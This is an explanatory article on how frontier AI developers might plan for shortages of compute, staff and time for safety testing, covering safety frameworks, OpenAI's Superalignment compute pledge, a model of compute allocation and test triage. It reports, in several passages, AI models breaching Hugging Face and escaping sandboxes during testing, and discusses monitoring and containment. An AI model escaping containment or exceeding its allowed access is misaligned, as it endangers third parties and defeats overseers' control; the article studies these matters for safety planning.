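# Contingency planning for frontier AI safety work when compute or evaluation capacity runs short

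## What safety work needs and how it runs short

Contingency planning for frontier AI safety work means deciding beforehand what to do when there aren't enough resources to test an AI model or make it safe. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Before they release a model, they need to find out what it can do, especially whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. This testing, and most of the work that follows from the results, takes computing power (compute), skilled people, secure places to run the tests, and time. Any of these can run short, often in the last days before a release, when a delay would hurt the company most.

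### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Many developers tie this work to a safety framework, a published policy that links what a model can do to the tests and protections it must have. Anthropic introduced the first version of its framework in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which also tests AI models. Nine of the twelve frameworks include capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards (the measures that limit harm from a model).

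OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a threshold works. It covers three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself) and has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model is Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model, even if it doesn't plan a release.

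The arrangement depends on a measurement, and measurements can be inconclusive. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company also said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. Nobody has attributed that doubt to a shortage of testers or compute, but either shortage would produce the same kind of doubt. A developer would then have to choose between releasing a model it does not understand and holding back one that may be harmless.

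Frameworks also carry more legal weight than they once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Developers can still revise them. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 the company replaced that series of policies with a substantially different version.

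### What the work consumes

Different kinds of safety work need different resources. Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do or tends to do. In red-teaming, people or AI systems try to make the model or its safeguards fail. Monitoring means watching a model in use for signs of misuse or misbehaviour. Developers also build and maintain safeguards, such as misuse filters and access restrictions. Their alignment research aims to make models behave as developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight.

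For evaluation there is a fairly exact public list of requirements. It sits in an appendix to the EU's code for developers of general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Companies that sign the code undertake to give their evaluation teams:

- access to the model, including where appropriate its internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards;
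- information about the model, its training data and earlier test results;
- enough time, for which the code offers at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods;
- compute for long test runs, for several runs side by side, and for repeats;
- adequate staff, with a doctorate, a recognised evaluation method or three years of relevant work as indicative qualifications;
- engineers who can inspect the results for software bugs and refusals.

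The need for engineers is easy to overlook. If a tool crashes halfway through a task or the model declines to attempt it, the score shows the same failure as if the model were unable to do the task. Someone has to read the records to tell these cases apart. A team short of engineers may therefore underestimate what a model can do, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

Compute is also only a small part of what evaluations require. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers and governments, estimated in *The Evals Gap* (2024) that running the tests is often only about a tenth of the total effort and cost. The rest goes into designing tests and interpreting the results, and a single good suite can occupy a small research team for several months. SWE-bench, a widely used set of 2,294 programming problems, included a significant number that were unsolvable or badly specified,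 so skilled engineers had to check problems by hand to produce a usable version. A developer that finds spare compute the week before a release can run its existing tests more often, but the extra compute doesn't replace the work of building new ones.

Red-teaming has no natural end, so it is tempting to cut it short. Apollo Research observed in 2024 that users had got around the safeguards of almost every recent model within hours or days of its release, after developers had presumably tried and failed to do the same. A small red team has to find weaknesses before a deadline, while a very large number of users can keep looking for them indefinitely.

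Giving outside testers access to a model also takes up the developer's resources. OpenAI has given them early snapshots of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, a direct view of the model's reasoning. Each arrangement needs security measures and people to run them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that wider access can strain a company's staff, who may lack the experience or time to set it up. They suggest shared standards and a dedicated liaison to reduce the load. Those would help, although the liaison role would also need to be staffed.

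Secure environments are sealed-off computer systems in which a model can attempt, say, a cyberattack without touching anything real. They need specialists to build and watch them. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which shows what can happen when containment fails. Monitoring and filtering use compute for as long as the model is in service. A filter that reads every exchange adds a little compute to each one, so the need grows with the number of users and is greatest when paying customers most want the same machines.

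### Three causes of shortage

Safety capacity can run short because an outside shock reduces supply, because testing becomes more expensive, or because the developer chooses to release faster or move resources elsewhere. These causes need quite different remedies, even though testers experience much the same thing in each case.

The best-documented shortages at frontier developers did not come from outside shocks, such as a fire in a data centre, a sudden restriction on chips or the insolvency of a testing contractor.

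The fullest account of these shortages is Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026. Some outside testers told Axios that they now had days to study a model before release, instead of the weeks they used to have. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testing groups and reached its usage cap before they could run large or thorough tests. Building tests hard enough to probe a model's hacking skills was also becoming too expensive, partly because bigger tests use more and more compute.

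This is testimony from a few people, some of whom sell testing services, but other evidence supports it. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators generally get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is under a quarter of the 20 business days in the *Code of Practice*.

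The price of software flaws is the clearest example of rising costs. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test in which models must find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has made public. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws on the market where hackers and governments trade them. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier developer suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save the money, but the test would run on other people's computers rather than in a secure environment.

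Ordinary tests have also become more expensive, because they now measure agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), running nine models through nine benchmarks once each for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000. Running each test eight times, to separate ability from luck, would cost roughly $320,000. Researchers can shrink older question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in nearly the same order. They have shrunk agent tests by a factor of two to three and a half at best, because each task is itself long and expensive.

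The compute bill alone probably matters little to a frontier developer. According to the same article, $40,000 is close to negligible beside the $50 million to $100 million that training a frontier model can cost. It is a serious sum for a university, a small testing company or a government institute, so rising prices hurt outside evaluators first. When a frontier developer runs out of evaluation capacity, it is more likely to have run short of qualified people or time than of money for compute, and the developer largely decides how much time to allow.

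Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". He attributes short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to this arrangement. His explanation is persuasive for the windows and access limits, which a developer could change immediately, but less so for the expense, because a legal right to test models would not lower the price of an undisclosed software flaw.

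The developer's own choices are the most contested cause, and most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but now sometimes had less than a week, which one of them called "reckless". When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a company spokesperson pointed it to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework. Short testing periods are hardest to justify for a developer's most powerful models, which are the ones City AM's account concerns. They can be reasonable for a small update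 to a model that has already passed its tests, and the EU code waives outside evaluation altogether for a model no riskier than one the developer has already assessed.

Compute depends on the same kind of choice. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to a Financial Times story that The Irish Times ran in February 2026 as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. People close to the company said that executives often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or granted them too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, disputed this and said that long-term research still took up most of the company's compute. Neither side gave a figure for safety compute, meaning the share of compute that goes to evaluation, monitoring, safeguards and alignment research. The complaints mostly came from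 other fields, such as video generation. The story is therefore good evidence of how a safety team could lose compute if executives refused its requests, but it does little to show that this has happened.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, and that the company described the change as part of a "streamlining process" ahead of its stock-market listing. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. It said that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), a corrected version of an earlier story, includes an apology and describes the departure of Dylan Scandinaro as head of preparedness as the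 only change. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Even the newspaper's account describes a change in who oversees the work more than a proven loss of people to do it.

The right contingency plan depends on what causes the shortage. A developer can hold spare capacity in case of a shock, and it can budget for rising prices. When the shortage comes from the developer's own choices, the only protection is to bind itself in advance, because the executives who would have to carry out the plan are the ones who caused the shortage.

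### The parts of a contingency plan

A contingency plan is a decision made in advance about what to do if a specified shortage occurs. A usable plan has four parts: a trigger (the measurable condition that puts the plan into effect), a fallback (the measure that replaces the planned one), a named person who decides, and a condition for returning to normal.

In a hypothetical example, a company schedules 20 business days of biological testing before a release. The trigger for its contingency plan is having fewer than half the tests complete with ten days left. The fallback is to release the model on time, but only to a small group of vetted customers. The head of safety, whose pay does not depend on the release date, makes the decision. The restriction ends when the team finishes the missing tests and a second team reviews the results.

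A plan that lacks any one of these goes wrong in a predictable way. Without a measurable trigger, people argue about whether there is a shortage until the release date arrives. If no one is named to decide, the heads of biology and cybersecurity may each claim the last available testers; on OpenAI's account of its own structure, that dispute would go to Jain. The return condition is probably the easiest to forget, and without it an emergency measure becomes normal practice. If the Financial Times was right in 2025, OpenAI's testing windows shrank from months to days, and OpenAI announced no point at which they would lengthen again.

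No frontier developer appears to have published a plan for a shortage of safety capacity. METR identified nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks, from capability thresholds to procedures for updating the policy, and a capacity shortage is not among them. The closest are the conditions for halting deployment, which nine frameworks include, and for halting development, which eight include. These apply when a model gains a dangerous capability before the safeguards for it are ready. A developer without enough testers to detect the capability would not learn that the condition had been met. METR was looking for what the frameworks have in common, so its list could have missed an unusual clause in one of them, and some frameworks have changed since. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports, outside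 review and governance, but no heading about shortages. Companies may also have plans they haven't published.

The European *Code of Practice* contains the closest thing to a published contingency provision. If a developer searches early for a qualified outside evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none, it may go ahead without one. It must then take the added uncertainty into account when it judges whether the model's risks are acceptable. The provision defines a trigger, but its fallback is rather thin because it does not specify how much weight the uncertainty should get or require the developer to arrange the missing evaluation later.

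There are four main views on how to fill this gap. Some want developers to reserve compute and trained staff for safety work in advance, so that a shortage elsewhere in the company does not affect it. Others expect any serious shortage to cause the loss of some safety work, and want developers to decide beforehand which work to drop first and which to keep longest. A stricter view is that developers should delay the model's release, or limit it to a restricted group of users, until the planned safety work is done. Others would let the safety requirements themselves tighten or loosen on stated terms as circumstances change.

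## The case for reserving compute and staff in advance

Supporters of a guaranteed share of compute for safety work argue that a safety team's requests are the easiest to put off during a shortage. Products bring in revenue and training runs have launch dates, while a safety team asks for chips to look for problems that may not exist. Putting off a request once causes no visible harm, so an executive can justify doing it again the next quarter. Supporters therefore want companies to set the share in advance, before anyone knows which product or model will need the chips.

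Competition for those chips is severe. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company would not have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. The Irish Times reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, declared a "code red" in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT after Google released a stronger model. A safety team that applied for compute that month would have been competing with work the company regarded as an emergency.

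When a team gets compute matters as well as how much it gets, because last-minute compute can't replace months of work on new tests. With a guaranteed share, a team can hire people and start long experiments, knowing that chips will be available when needed. The guarantee also has to cover testers and engineers, so that managers can't move them to a product launch.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

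OpenAI promised something close to this in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, but disbanded the team within a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised amount, citing half a dozen people familiar with the work.

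As part of its ordinary budgeting, OpenAI reassessed compute every quarter and gave the team far less than 20 percent. Between budget meetings, researchers could request extra chips ("flex" compute), but executives routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the team's more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute.

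Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to the story. But their account matches that of Jan Leike, who co-led the team and said publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, reports that the magazine put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent. The exact figure is less certain than the shortfall, which all of Kahn's sources confirmed.

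If those accounts are right, OpenAI broke its promise, but it had also worded the promise badly. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20 percent every year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent at first with most of the total in the fourth year. An executive could therefore refuse a request in any quarter and still say the company would catch up later. The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share would shrink as the company grew. If total compute doubled every year, even the most generous reading, 20 percent of the 2023 amount every year, would have left the team with 2.5 percent of the total by the start of the fourth year.

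The team also depended on Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, who was, according to Kahn's sources, the only member with enough standing to win arguments about compute. He voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never came back to work after Altman returned. Five sources said the compute problems then got worse, though another said they had existed from the beginning. A team that needs a powerful advocate to secure its share of compute every quarter has little protection in a shortage, because the advocate may have left by then.

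Supporters of a reserve can fairly say that OpenAI never tried one, because it announced a number and left each allocation to executives who also had to supply everyone else. Under a firmer commitment, a developer could, for example, set aside 10 percent of all the chip-hours it uses each quarter. The head of safety could lend unused hours to training teams and recall them within a day. Ten evaluation engineers would belong to the reserve, and no product manager could reassign them. Only the board could lower the share, and it would have to publish the change. The 10 percent is arbitrary, since the right share depends on demand that the developer can't predict exactly.

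### Proposed and actual shares

Suggestions for how large the share should be vary widely, partly because people measure different things. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). That is a share of research spending rather than of all compute, much of which serves customers.

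In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed a different scheme in *How to pace the US frontier*. The US government would require frontier developers to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving only 5 percent for making models more capable. This is meant to slow development as well as fund safety, and the large customer share would let companies keep earning. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies in effect spent it all on capability. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, which would help the testing groups that now run into usage caps.

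Developers' actual shares appear to be much lower. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, according to Gan, and safety's share of the company's total compute would be smaller still. OpenAI reportedly moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety in September 2026, after a summer in which its models had broken out of their test environments. That is a substantial amount for a company as short of chips as Brockman described. But executives who move compute to safety after an incident can move it back once attention fades, which a reserve is supposed to prevent.

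In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, in a passage that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. A developer organised this way can quickly give chips to a safety team or take them away. The filing also states that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity, so other users will want any chips held in reserve.

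### Who should give up the compute, and when

Giving safety a larger share of compute leaves less for serving customers or for research that makes models more capable. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model to compare these two options. It covers a hypothetical 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, a regulator decides how one developer divides its compute, trying to minimise the chance of a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, while limiting how much service customers lose and how long each advance is delayed.

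The model starts from a simple constraint:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share of compute for capability research, s is the share for safety research, and i is the share for inference (running finished models for customers). In the reference case, which Gan calls full speed, x is 50 percent, s is 5 percent and i is 45 percent. Safety then gets about 9 percent of all research compute, which is higher than Anthropic's estimate of its own share. Total compute doubles every six months, so a constant share provides more compute over time.

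Capability advances at this pace:

pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is the level of capability so far, K is total compute, and φ(F) measures how much a model of that level speeds up research. The exponent ε, the elasticity, determines how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets it at one half, so the pace varies with the square root of research compute. A developer that halves its research share still progresses at about 71 percent of its former speed. It finishes the period only 4.1 months late, in month 22 instead of month 18, because its growing stock of chips partly offsets the loss.

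The danger of a catastrophe in any month is:

danger = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of each month spent at a given capability level. The second term is the danger of each step up in capability, however quickly the developer takes it. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves all later danger. Extra compute adds to this stock with diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Half of the learning at the reference share needs no dedicated compute.

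If the extra safety compute comes from customers, they lose some service but new capabilities arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level but also keeps the developer at every dangerous level for longer. In Gan's main comparison, the benefit of slower progress outweighs the harm, and a unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than a unit taken from customers. Customers are still affected indirectly, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when it finishes.

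Which source of extra safety compute does less harm depends on the second wait. If customers could use less than 63.5 percent of all compute once the period ends, delay harms them fairly little, and capability research should supply the extra compute. Above 63.5 percent, delay does enough harm that customers should supply it.

That threshold depends heavily on judgments nobody can make with much confidence. It drops to 42.9 percent if extra service keeps most of its value as customers get more of it. If that value falls away quickly, the threshold rises to 239.9 percent, and the compute should come from capability research no matter how much customers can use. The starting split also matters, because once capability research has more than 64 percent of compute, cutting it causes so little delay that it is always the better source. Gan applies this to Anthropic, whose filing implies that at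 least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. On that basis, extra safety compute should come from capability research. However, the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, and the equivalent figure for 2025 was 62 percent, just below the 64 percent cutoff. A fixed rule about where safety compute comes from could therefore be out of date within a year.

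In the model, it is better to devote compute to safety early, because knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that follows, and customers lose less when chips are fewer and models weaker. In the best schedule that Gan tested where only customers bear the loss, safety begins with more than a third of all compute. Its share then falls until it reaches the 5 percent minimum halfway to the final capability level.

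| Schedule | Safety's share of compute | Modelled chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant reserve, paid for by customers | 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| Early reserve, paid for by customers | More than a third, falling to 5% | 51% |

Both reserves reduce the services customers receive over the 18 months by about 11.5 percent. If the full-speed chance is 25 percent instead of 75, the early reserve lowers it to 14 percent. These figures are scenario results, not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed the reference split of compute. The difference between the schedules is more informative than the levels. Better timing removes almost seven percentage points of risk without further reducing customers' services.

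Even that comparison depends on an assumption that favours early spending. In the model, stronger AI speeds up capability research tenfold over the period, but in the main case the productivity of safety research stays constant. The AI Futures Project expects more capable systems to be useful for alignment, and it values time late in the process most, when the danger is also greatest. Gan calculates that raising safety's share relative to customers' over time could make sense only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the period. A tenfold gain, matching that in capability research, would exceed this threshold. AI seems unlikely to speed up capability research that much without helping safety research too, so a developer that spends heavily at the start should also keep a right to claim more later.

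The model offers firmer support for committing in advance. Gan had the regulator fix constant shares before learning how well safety research works. In ten versions of the model where safety work did not speed up capability, these shares came within 0.28 percentage points of the best constant shares chosen with full knowledge. Waiting to learn more about safety research is therefore a weak reason not to set a share. When safety work did speed up capability, the gap was larger, reaching 5.9 points in the main case, because customers then gave up less for safety compute and the regulator could have reserved more.

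The model cannot show whether a real company would keep the commitment, because in the model the developer has no interests of its own, and the regulator can see how the developer uses every chip and can enforce the split. Neither condition held for the Superalignment team.

### Checking the share

Outsiders can see very little of how a developer uses its chips. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* collected the titles of companies' publications and used a Google model to estimate whether each was about safety. Its percentages describe what companies choose to publish. A team could produce ten short papers with almost no compute, while a single large experiment might use thousands of chips and never be published.

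An auditor inside the company would do better, but might still lack the necessary records. Anthropic plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to the filing that Gan quotes. Its 6 percent estimate relied on best-effort labels for a single week. The company would have to label its workloads consistently and keep the records before anyone could audit a reserve.

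In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that his company would embed third-party evaluators to report incidents and track safety practices, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Evaluators with access to usage records could also check the share of compute that goes to safety research, but only if a required share had been set. Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for independent auditors, but Gan points out that it sets no amount of compute for safety research.

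Auditors would also have to decide what counts as safety research. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may both reduce the risk of misbehaviour and improve the product. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capability research, because most research involves both and the company knows far more about its own work. It proposes that the company publish all code and results from the reserved compute by default, though auditors could approve exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used the reserve for capability research would then pay for all of the work but share the benefits with every competitor.

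Publication may lead a company to keep its best models and methods out of the reserve for fear of leaking them, and research on older systems may miss the dangers of new ones. The AI Futures Project recognises this and considers a private alternative competitive with publication. Under this alternative, auditors confirm that the work is about safety and estimate how much it would improve the company's main models. The private version seems better suited to contingency planning, because some results, such as detailed records of how a model fails a biological weapons test, shouldn't be public. Test runs and monitoring are also easier for an auditor to recognise than open-ended research, because each has a stated purpose and a result.

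The possibility that safety work also advances capability is a serious objection to a reserve meant to slow development, but it has little force against a modest reserve meant to keep testing going during a shortage. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety compute advances capability about a fifth as much as capability compute does, and Gan uses the same proportion in the versions that include this effect. Neither measured it. Under the proposed 25 percent safety minimum, the effect would equal another 5 percent of compute for capability research, doubling the 5 percent that the rule allows. In Gan's reference split, where safety has 5 percent, it would add the equivalent of one percentage point to capability research's 50.

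### People to use the compute

Gan's model omits staff and assumes that knowledge grows with the share of compute, regardless of who is there to use it. But by August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). If the company had honoured its 20 percent compute pledge in full, there would have been nobody to design or interpret experiments for much of that compute.

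People disagree about how small a safety team can be and still be useful. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines ten worried employees with about 3 percent of the compute at a company that pays lip service to safety. Shlegeris argues that they could still reduce risk substantially if their safeguards took few resources and were easy for colleagues to comply with. A commenter drawing on experience at Google thought even this was too hopeful. Ten people among a thousand researchers would be 1 percent of the staff, and the commenter expected them to get a smaller share of the compute, perhaps 0.3 percent, because the company would value their work less than other research.

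The same commenter believed that useful work was possible with 0.3 percent, and that the larger obstacle was that almost every useful safety measure makes other people's work harder, if only because the safety team has to interrupt colleagues for information. Shlegeris imagines a company where staff are fairly free to start their own projects, which makes cooperation easier to get than in most large firms. The commenter's point probably holds for most developers, so a reserve needs to include authority as well as chips. Engineers who must ask a product team for permission to inspect a model can lose days in a shortage, however much compute they have.

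Compute can replace some human labour. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). That figure measures how much the agents work, not whether they can tell a valid safety test from a broken one. People who can make that judgment take longer to replace than any other part of a reserve, so a developer with a limited budget should probably secure them before securing more chips.

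Reserved staff also need testing time, which a company can't stockpile. Sources told Fortune that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its 2024 launch. Extra testers could have run more checks in parallel, but they couldn't have finished a check that takes three weeks.

### When the reserve is too small

A share of compute and staff that is adequate in an ordinary quarter can fall far short in an emergency. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed test environment. The company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run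 was still on hold when PYMNTS published *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If this figure applies to each monitored workload, a reserve of 5 percent of all compute would cover monitoring for workloads that use a quarter of the company's chips, with nothing left for evaluations or alignment research. If OpenAI had fixed the reserve a year earlier, based on the compute that monitoring used then, the reserve would probably have been too small.

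A guaranteed minimum may also become a maximum, because an executive who receives an urgent request can answer that the safety team already has its share. Without a reserve, the executive would at least have to consider the request on its merits. This worry is reasonable, but leaving each case to an executive's judgment is hardly safer, since the Superalignment team had no secure budget and its extra requests were also unsuccessful.

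A better design gives the safety team a fixed minimum and an automatic claim on more. In a hypothetical version, the team normally holds 8 percent of compute. If a model escapes a test environment, or if planned evaluations fall more than five days behind, the share rises to 20 percent for up to a month, and the extra chips come from training. The head of safety can start the transfer without asking anyone, but only the board can extend it. A fungible pool of compute makes the transfer practical. However, Gan notes that Anthropic also warns in its filing that leased or dedicated machines may be poorly suited to its needs. The developer would have to check beforehand that its monitoring and test software runs on the chips it plans to borrow.

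Moving compute to safety delays training only slightly. In Gan's model, moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety for the entire 18 months delays the finish by 0.11 months, or about three days. Moving 12 points for a single month would cause a far shorter delay than moving them for the whole period. A real training run might lose more time than the model's smooth equation suggests, since engineers have to stop and restart it, but the delay would still be small compared with the two-week pause that OpenAI accepted in August.

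Staff are much harder to reassign than chips, because an engineer from a product team may need weeks to learn how to run a dangerous-capability test. Even a well-designed reserve can run out of qualified staff before it runs out of compute. The developer then has to decide which safety work to leave undone.

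## The case for cutting safety work in a planned order

People who favour a planned order want a developer that is short of testers or time to decide what to drop based on risk. Without a plan, developers usually keep the work that is easiest to do. They run a test that can finish unattended overnight and postpone one that needs four virologists in the same week, even if the virologists are more likely to find something dangerous. Under a planned order, the developer would rank its safety work while no release is pending, much as a hospital writes its triage rules before an emergency.

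People who rank tests during launch week can often guess which result would delay the launch. If early signs suggest that a model is good at hacking, a manager under pressure has a motive to call the hacking test dispensable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that some companies write down their methods and scoring rules before an assessment, which helps stop them from adjusting the criteria afterwards. Ranking tests in advance applies the same precaution to the choice of which tests to run.

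### From cheap tests to costly ones

The Forum's report describes three common kinds of assessment. The one that takes the fewest resources compares the new model with one the developer has already assessed. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than a model that was safe to release without safeguards, the developer can stop there. It can also stop if the two models are about equally capable and the new one will have the same safeguards. These comparisons mostly use automated question sets, and a team can finish them within days.

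If the new model scores clearly higher, a comparison may not settle the matter, and the developer can turn to a bottleneck assessment, which tests a single skill that experts believe attackers need, but lack, to cause serious harm. For example, if novices fail to make biological weapons mainly because they lack laboratory skills, testers check whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. They often compare the results with the performance of human experts. If a novice using the model still performs far below an expert, testers can treat that as evidence that the lack of skill remains an obstacle. For a model near a dangerous level, the assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if a finding needs closer study.

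A threat simulation goes further and acts out a large part of an attack, with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. In biology, one group of novices might attempt a series of laboratory tasks with the model's help while a control group uses ordinary resources, and researchers compare the groups' success rates. These studies provide the most direct evidence available. Because they are expensive and may not be feasible for every release, the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically on representative models.

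Outside testers who get less than a week with a model can therefore complete a comparison and perhaps a quick bottleneck test. They don't have time for the simulation, so it gets dropped without anyone deciding to drop it. Supporters of a planned order want the developer to make that choice openly and give a reason.

A developer that settles for a less resource-intensive test also accepts a different kind of error. Question sets are only indirectly connected to real harm. A bottleneck test depends on experts having picked the right skill. For example, a model that can't devise new biological threats may still help someone make a known one. Simulations with too few participants can miss an effect, and smaller versions of any test also have statistical limits.

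The ladder is useful in a shortage because it includes a rule for stopping. The developer moves to a test that needs more resources only when the previous one can't settle the question. The ladder also offers a substitute for the test that needs the most resources. If a model overcomes every bottleneck that experts can identify, the developer may add precautionary safeguards instead of running a simulation to measure exactly how dangerous it is. Replacing a missing test with a stronger safeguard makes a planned cut defensible, provided that the safeguard exists and works.

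OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a simpler division. Every model the framework covers goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. If the model stays below all of these scores, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, may recommend no further action. When the group needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive". Deep dives include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside testers.

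OpenAI adopted this division because it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. The deep dives are also supposed to confirm periodically that the automated tests measure what they should. If the company skips them because it is short of experts, it may keep using pass marks that were last checked on a much weaker model. A good priority list would therefore record when experts last checked each automated test, and give the next check higher priority as time passes.

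The framework also explicitly ranks biological evaluations ahead of chemical ones. OpenAI chose this order because a biological attack could do more harm, and it uses the biology results as indicators for both fields. This saves work, but a model that is unusually strong in chemistry could get less scrutiny than it needs.

### What OpenAI moved first

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide which of its work to put first during a shortage of secure computer environments. After its models breached Hugging Face, the company stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with possible access to the internet. Engineers soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant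 number of workloads were still waiting on 18 August to move to stricter environments, and the company was moving safety and alignment work first.

That is the order supporters would want. It is also practical, because the results of safety work help a company decide what else it can restart. But it only ranks safety research ahead of other research, and doesn't settle whether, for example, a biology evaluation should come before an alignment experiment. OpenAI also doesn't say it set this order before the incident. The company made the choice during a pause in some of its training, while the public was watching. A shortage that nobody outside the company knew about would be a harder test of its priorities.

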